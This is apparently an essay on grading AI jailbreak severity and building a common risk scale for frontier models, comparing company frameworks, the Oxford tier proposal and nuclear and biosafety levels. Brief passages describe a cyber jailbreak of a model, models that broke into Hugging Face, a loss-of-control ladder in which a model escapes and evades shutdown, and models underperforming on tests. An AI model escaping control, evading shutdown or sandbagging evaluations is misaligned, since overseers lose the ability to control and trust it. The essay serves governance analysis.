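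The Frontier Model Forum's proposal adapts the idea. It rates a jailbreak by how much capability an attacker gains, its scope and how easily people can deploy it, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026). Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum, and its *Publications* page records that Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Its members include Amazon, which reported the Fable 5 jailbreak, and Anthropic, which disputed how serious it was. The rating is still a proposal, and it isn't clear which members, if any, have agreed to use it.

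### How the dimensions could combine

An early draft from Anthropic has similar dimensions and explains how to combine them, though the Forum may do it differently. Anthropic had published the draft by 3 July, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. It covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, and an assessor scores each one on four questions:

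| Dimension | Question |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have? |
| Breadth | On how many kinds of target or attack does it work? |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort does it take to turn it into a working attack? |
| Discoverability | How easily can attackers obtain it? |

The assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into one of five Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) levels, from CJS-0 (none) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops there and assigns CJS-0. Otherwise, assessors can raise the calculated level but not lower it.

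Adding the scores can put jailbreaks in a strange order. Suppose all four dimensions run from 0 to 4, as capability gain does, and researchers find two jailbreaks for Model M:

| | Gain | Breadth | Ease | Discoverability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public trick that helps beginners a little | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 13 |
| Confidential method that greatly helps experts with one kind of attack | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

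The public trick scores more than twice as high as the confidential method, though most security officials would probably worry more about the confidential one. The power to raise a level is meant for such cases. Anthropic's examples include a narrow or unreliable jailbreak that reveals a critical, hard-to-find flaw in widely used software. But using that power requires the judgement that a formula was supposed to replace. The total also goes out of date quickly. If somebody posted the confidential method online, its discoverability score would rise from 0 to 4 and its total from 6 to 10.

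The baseline matters even more. Anthropic measures capability gain against the tools available on the day of the assessment. Its example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell just before then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak today would be CJS-0 because every scanner already detects the flaw.

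That is reasonable for deciding how urgently to fix a jailbreak, but it also favours the developer. Anthropic had argued in June that weaker public models could do what the jailbroken Fable 5 did. Under its own draft, accepting that argument would reduce the score to zero or close to it. A moving baseline also brings back the "boiling frog" problem. An assessor could guard against it by publishing a second score with a fixed baseline, like the one in Anthropic's CB-2 threshold.

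### What a severity rating can't measure

A severity rating applies to one jailbreak, so a model's overall risk also depends on how many others exist. If nobody has reported a jailbreak for a model, its safeguards may be excellent or few people may have tried. A rating also doesn't cover harm that needs no jailbreak, such as theft of the model, misuse by an approved customer or an agent that causes damage on its own. A rating means very little for an open-weight model, because users can remove the safeguards.

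It also doesn't include how many people want to carry out the attack. Software security has the same gap, and specialists have partly filled it with EPSS, a separate system that estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a given flaw. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* looks for lessons in both CVSS and EPSS. A jailbreak equivalent of EPSS would need records of which jailbreaks criminals have used, and developers hold most of that information.

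The rating would be most useful if companies and governments decided in advance how to respond to each level. For example, they could agree that a developer must fix a CJS-3 jailbreak within a week, and that officials may consider suspending a model only at CJS-4. Someone other than the developer would then need to be able to check the rating.

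## Proposals for one common scale

A shared severity rating for jailbreaks would let people compare one kind of failure. Several groups want to go further and rate whole models on a single set of risk levels that means the same thing whoever built the model. Each company currently defines its own levels.

### How far the company frameworks disagree

The safety frameworks of the 12 companies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* share several components, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, protection for the model's weights and safeguards on its use. The frameworks differ in what they count as reaching a threshold.

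In Meta's first framework, from February 2025, a model's rating depends heavily on how the risk levels are worded. Meta would rate a model critical, and stop developing it, if the model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of Meta's catastrophic scenarios and Meta couldn't reduce the risk. It would rate a model high if the model gave significant help without making the scenario possible, and would hold back the release until safeguards had lowered the risk.

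Suppose Model M can guide a chemistry graduate through making a known nerve agent, and a rival's downloadable model can do the same.

| Framework and level | What puts a model at this level | Model M |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significant help with known weapons for people with a basic technical background | Reached |
| OpenAI (2025), High | Meaningful help of the same kind, compared with the tools of 2021 | Reached |
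| Google DeepMind, critical capability level | An ability that could pose severe risk without extra safeguards | Probably reached |
| Meta (2025), critical | Uniquely enables a catastrophic scenario | Not reached, on a strict reading |

On that strict reading, Meta could cite the rival's model and the rival could cite Meta's, so neither model would ever be critical. The test has the same merit as any measure of marginal risk, but Meta stood to benefit from it. Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025) calls open release essential to American leadership in technology. A company that publishes its weights also can't rely on safeguards that users can remove.

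Companies also divide up the dangers differently. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The company's Preparedness Framework, which produced the Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra, has no level for manipulation. In April 2026, version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) added "tracked" capability levels alongside the critical ones in some fields. Customers have nowhere to look up whether Google's "tracked" is above or below OpenAI's "High".

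No one can add up AI risk levels or compare them with the risk from a power station, because most are capability thresholds. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) distinguishes capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which quantify the harm.

### Scoring the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 company frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which the researchers adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. For each of the 780 scores, the researchers published the passage they relied on, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

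| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from combining the companies' best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

A company that copied its rivals' best practice on every criterion would score 54% overall, three times the median. The gap is widest for governance, where companies can borrow arrangements from older industries. It is narrowest for analysis, which turns evidence into a risk level, and where even the best practices score only 39%.

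Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable criteria. Most used phrases like "may consider" for important decisions such as pausing development. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, which Stelling and colleagues warn could let standards fall across the industry. Some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation.

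The scores cover only what companies wrote, so a company that writes a good framework and ignores it does better than a careful one with a thin document. The researchers also checked whether a commitment was present, not whether it was good, so a company that openly accepted one catastrophe every ten years might score as well for stating its tolerance as one that accepted one every million years. Scoring also involves judgement, and three of the six researchers had helped write the risk management framework on which the criteria are based. The researchers concede that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since revised their frameworks.

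Newer grades cover company safety more broadly. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) again gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, but ranked OpenAI first on risk assessment for running a broader set of tests and working with a range of outside testers. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Mistral, xAI and DeepSeek all received failing grades, with Mistral in last place.

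Neither ranking gives a model a risk level. A company with an excellent framework can still build a very dangerous model, in which case it probably needs the framework more. A company can also score well without explaining its thresholds. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) found that Anthropic, the top scorer, had not explained at the time how it set its thresholds and described itself as "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold".

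### The Oxford proposal

In June 2025, Caputo and colleagues set out the groundwork for a "gold standard" for risk tiers, based on a meeting of experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. In their example, the tiers are acceptable, risky, dangerous and unacceptable. A developer that can't reduce a system's risk to an acceptable level would not be allowed to deploy it.

The method for assigning a tier depends on the danger. Assessors should use numbers where they can, stating the probability of a given amount of harm. Caputo and colleagues think cyberattacks suit this approach for three reasons. First, there is a long record of ordinary attacks to compare with. Second, attackers will probably use AI to break into weak systems before hardened ones, so small harms should appear before large ones. Third, companies already report many incidents, so researchers can see how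 the risk is changing.

For other dangers, the possible error in a numerical estimate is too large, or the harm is hard to express as a number at all. Loss of control is an example of the first problem and damage to fundamental rights of the second. Here assessors would write scenarios in advance. The complete scenario would be the top tier, and partial versions of it would be the lower ones. An invented ladder for loss of control might look like this:

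| Tier | What Model M does, in tests or in use |
|---|---|
| Acceptable | Stays inside its test environment |
| Risky | Tries to get out, but basic controls stop it |
| Dangerous | Gets out and enters another company's systems, but staff can still shut it down |
| Unacceptable | Keeps running somewhere its developer can't shut it down |

The models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 would probably have been rated dangerous on this ladder, without anyone having to estimate a probability. The ladder's weakness is that someone has to think of the right scenario beforehand.

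The Oxford group puts capability tests last, for dangers that suit neither numbers nor scenarios, which reverses what companies do now. Koessler and colleagues would rely mainly on capability thresholds, but they were giving advice for the present, while the Oxford group was describing a standard to work towards, so the two disagree less than they seem to. The evidence so far favours waiting before relying on numbers, even for cyberattacks, the Oxford group's best case. In SaferAI's study, the human and simulated experts' estimates for the same ransomware attack could differ more than tenfold.

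A safety margin is one way to allow for errors of that size. Stelling and colleagues want thresholds to include margins because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly. If the limit for Model M were $1 billion of added harm a year and the estimate could be ten times too low, the developer would have to act when the estimate reached $100 million. If that estimate is right, however, the developer restricts a model that carries only a tenth of the permitted risk.

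Caputo and colleagues also want developers to rate a system repeatedly, from before training until after release. For example, a forecast before training might put Model M in the risky tier, so its developer would strengthen security before there was a model to steal. Tests at the end of training might raise the rating to dangerous. Safeguards could lower it enough for release, and a jailbreak that spread online three months later could raise it again. The developer would then have to carry out a response it had chosen in advance, such as limiting access until it had a fix.

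The proposal divides the work sensibly between developers and government institutes. A developer can test its own model but knows little about how many criminals want to use it or how well hospitals defend their networks, so the institutes would supply that information. Caputo and colleagues would eventually also weigh a model's benefits against its risks, but they say nobody can yet measure the benefits well enough.

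The proposal acknowledges that its scale is unfinished. The tiers have no cut-off values. Mixing methods also means that assessments would use the same labels without yet sharing a unit, so a "dangerous" rating based on a dollar estimate may describe a very different amount of risk from one based on a scenario.

### Hazard levels set by the US government

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a short American proposal that was circulating in November, would have federal agencies write the scale. The document names no author or sponsor, so its political support is hard to judge. It reads like a summary for voters and members of Congress rather than a bill.

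Under one proposal, NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence, national security and health agencies would together define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test them against real incidents and publish them within six months.

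Federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models. They would have full access to models and facilities, and would check during development whether the safeguards matched each model's level. Their job would be limited to national security, so they couldn't interfere with business decisions or what a chatbot may talk about. The proposal compares the examiners to the officials who oversee large banks and nuclear plants. It would also require independent testing of military AI before use. Companies that knowingly concealed serious risks could be liable for the resulting harm.

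Agencies could probably describe levels in words within the six-month deadline, but building tests that separate one level from the next would take longer. Britain's AISI needed five months to build a single simulated network for testing hacking ability.

### Nuclear categories and biosafety levels

The idea for the proposal's hazard scale comes from two existing systems. The US Energy Department sorts its nuclear facilities into three hazard categories by how far the effects of an accident could reach. An accident could have significant effects beyond the site at a Category 1 facility, across the site at Category 2, and only close to the accident at Category 3.

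For most facilities other than large reactors, officials start with the amount of radioactive material. Each material has a threshold quantity, and a facility with several materials adds up the fractions. Suppose the threshold for a category is 10 grams of one material and 100 grams of another. A laboratory with 6 grams of the first and 50 grams of the second has:

6/10 + 50/100 = 1.1

The total is above 1, so the laboratory is in that category, although neither material alone would have put it there. The category describes the inherent risk, which is the risk if nothing stops the release. The facility's managers then have to show that their safeguards are good enough for that risk.

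Biosafety levels set out how a laboratory should contain the microbes it handles. They come from guidance by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health.

| Level | Typical microbe | Typical safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless strains of *E. coli* | Hand-washing and ordinary good practice |
| 2 | *Salmonella* | Restricted access, and cabinets for work that creates splashes or fine droplets |
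| 3 | The tuberculosis bacterium | Controlled airflow and two sets of self-closing doors |
| 4 | Ebola virus | Sealed cabinets or suits with their own air supply, in an isolated area |

The biosafety level depends on both the microbe and the work being done with it. A laboratory can run routine tests on samples from COVID-19 patients at Level 2 but should grow the virus only at Level 3. Anthropic had this system in mind when it named its AI Safety Levels.

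The comparison with AI is weakest on measurement. Six grams of plutonium weigh the same whoever weighs them, but Model M's hacking score depends on how many attempts and which tools the testers allow, and perhaps on whether the model performs as well as it can. Biologists can also draw on decades of recorded infections when they decide how dangerous a microbe is, while models released last month have no comparable record.

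Containment also works differently for AI. A Level 4 laboratory protects the public by keeping Ebola inside, whereas a company trains a model in order to give people access to it. An inventory will reveal that plutonium has been stolen, but a thief can copy a model's weights without altering the original, then make as many more copies as there are computers to run them. Better software can also make an existing model more capable, which isn't true of a microbe in a freezer.

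Part of the comparison still holds. In both older systems, a public body describes the levels and matches safeguards to them before a particular case comes up. The nuclear system also rates the hazard before it considers safeguards, which would have helped in the dispute over Claude Fable 5. These are good reasons to have a common rulebook for AI, but they don't show that it could be nearly as precise as the older ones.

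### What formal standards supply

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's code of practice already requires something close to risk tiers for frontier models, but lets each company define them. The tiers have to be measurable and based on capabilities, and include at least one that the company's model hasn't reached. The company also has to allow a safety margin. The code is voluntary, but signing it is one way to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act.

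METR (2025) published a fill-in template based mainly on the code, with a section for each company's own tiers. Two companies could complete that section carefully, both satisfy the code, and end up with scales that nobody could convert into each other. METR says it doesn't believe the template reduces risks to acceptable levels.

International standards mostly prescribe a process. ISO/IEC 42001 sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems, and ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on finding, analysing and treating risks. Neither fixes a level at which a model becomes too dangerous, and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework explicitly leaves risk tolerance to the organisation that uses it. If the developer of Model M had a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, customers would know that the developer followed certain procedures, but not how risky the model was. The European standards for high-risk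 systems under the AI Act also concentrate on process, and they concern products such as the applicant-ranking software more than the models they are built on.

The clearest example of a draft formal standard with fixed levels is China's TC260 draft of July 2026. It has five levels, but it grades applications and leaves the final step to the assessor's judgement. On 18 November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight. If California writes its own levels before federal agencies do, the United States could have two scales.

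According to Hashim and colleagues, a White House group called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Without a common scale, these auditors can check whether a company followed its own rules, but they have no shared standard for judging whether those rules were strict enough.

### The case for one scale

The simplest argument for a common scale is that people could compare models. An employer choosing between two suppliers, or an official deciding which model to examine first, could use the ratings instead of studying two frameworks and guessing how they relate.

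A common scale would also help governments see the total risk. Suppose each of 12 companies decides that a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe is acceptable, and the chances are independent. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is:

1 − 0.99^12 ≈ 11.4% a year

Each company could truthfully report that it had stayed within its limit. To keep the total at 1%, each would have to stay below about 0.08%. No company can work out that lower limit from its own framework, because it depends on how much risk the others are taking. Caputo and colleagues don't do this calculation, but they point out that the public is accepting the combined risk from all the companies, while most discussion concerns one company at a time.

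The third argument is about enforcement. In California, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, which gives companies a reason to write vague ones. If Model M's developer promises to pause training when the model solves half of a named set of hacking tasks, anyone with the results can tell if it breaks that promise. It would be much harder to show that a rival had broken a promise to "consider appropriate measures". With common levels and fixed duties, a company that makes specific promises would no longer take on more legal risk than one that makes vague promises.

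Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and more than a dozen other organisations, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, made a similar case to Senate leaders in September. They asked for binding safety standards set by the government instead of AI companies, and for compulsory independent audits. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for "harmonized frameworks" for the transparency and accountability of frontier laboratories, which is a weaker demand than common risk levels.

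### Objections and replies

Many sceptics think the science isn't ready for a common scale. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a proposed federal framework, points out that there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control, or even cyber, chemical and biological capabilities. An official risk level based on a poor test could be worse than no level at all, because people would trust it.

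The usual reply is to start with what exists and improve it. OpenAI argues for agreeing on safeguards now and strengthening the rules as capabilities grow, and Caputo and colleagues think even imperfect risk management could prevent serious harm. This argument is fairly convincing for cyberattacks, because AISI's test network clearly separated GPT-5.6 Sol from the two Astra models. It is much less convincing for loss of control, where a level would be based on a handful of incidents. A common scale could begin with cyber and add other fields when the tests improve, but it would leave out some of the worst dangers until then.

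The Institute for Security and Technology also worries that Congress could override state AI laws before the federal tests are in place, so that for a while neither system would work. Lawmakers can avoid this by keeping state laws in force, as all three main bills in Congress would.

A common scale could also make mistakes hard to correct. If regulators had tied a risk level to the Cybench hacking test in late 2025, the level would have been nearly useless by July 2026. Anthropic gave up its fixed lists of controls partly because it found them too rigid. If 12 companies all use the same flawed test, they will all miss a danger that one of them might have noticed with a different method.

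Regulators could reduce both problems by fixing the meaning of each level and letting the tests change. For example, a level defined as "can take over a well-defended company network without human help" will still make sense when today's test networks are obsolete. Regulators could also require every developer to run the common tests and allow it to add its own. The higher rating would count, as it does when Australian officials disagree about the risk of a government system. This would preserve some variety in testing without letting a company choose the method that gives its model the lowest risk rating.

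Large companies might also capture the process. Under the framework that the Institute for Security and Technology criticises, the government's testing centre would develop the methods with the companies it measures. Those companies have the unreleased models, the computing power and many of the experts, so officials would struggle to do this without them. But a company could push for tests that its safeguards already pass, or for tests too expensive for a smaller competitor.

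This danger is real, but companies currently write their frameworks alone. If they had to defend a weak threshold in a public consultation, outsiders could at least object. Publishing the method would also let independent laboratories repeat the tests. The government's independence may be the harder problem. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards were asked to report informally to a White House office. After the order against Anthropic's models in June, a company that had quarrelled with the administration might reasonably distrust a rating from that centre. Published criteria wouldn't remove political pressure, but they would make a biased rating easier to spot.

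The hardest objection is that no expert can say how much risk is acceptable. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists "Define the harms and acceptable risks" first among ten gaps in how the UK deals with AI. Caputo and colleagues suggest surveying the people affected, or inferring their tolerance from risks they already take. But people who accept the risk of driving also benefit from it, while many of the people a frontier model endangers may never use one.

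A limit borrowed from another industry may not suit AI either. British nuclear regulators broadly accept a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death, which is reasonable for people who live near a power station. If a widely available model exposed everyone in the world to the same risk, it would kill about 8,000 people a year on average, and those deaths might all happen in a single event.

Supporters of a common scale reply that somebody makes this choice with or without one. Company executives mostly make it now, and the vague wording of their frameworks hides what they have chosen. A legislature has a much better claim to decide, and could set the limit while leaving the measurements to technical agencies.

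Countries could also use the same scale but set different limits. Britain might require approval for any model at level 3 or above, while the United States required it only from level 4. Model M's developer would still run the tests only once, and people in both countries could see how much risk their governments had accepted.
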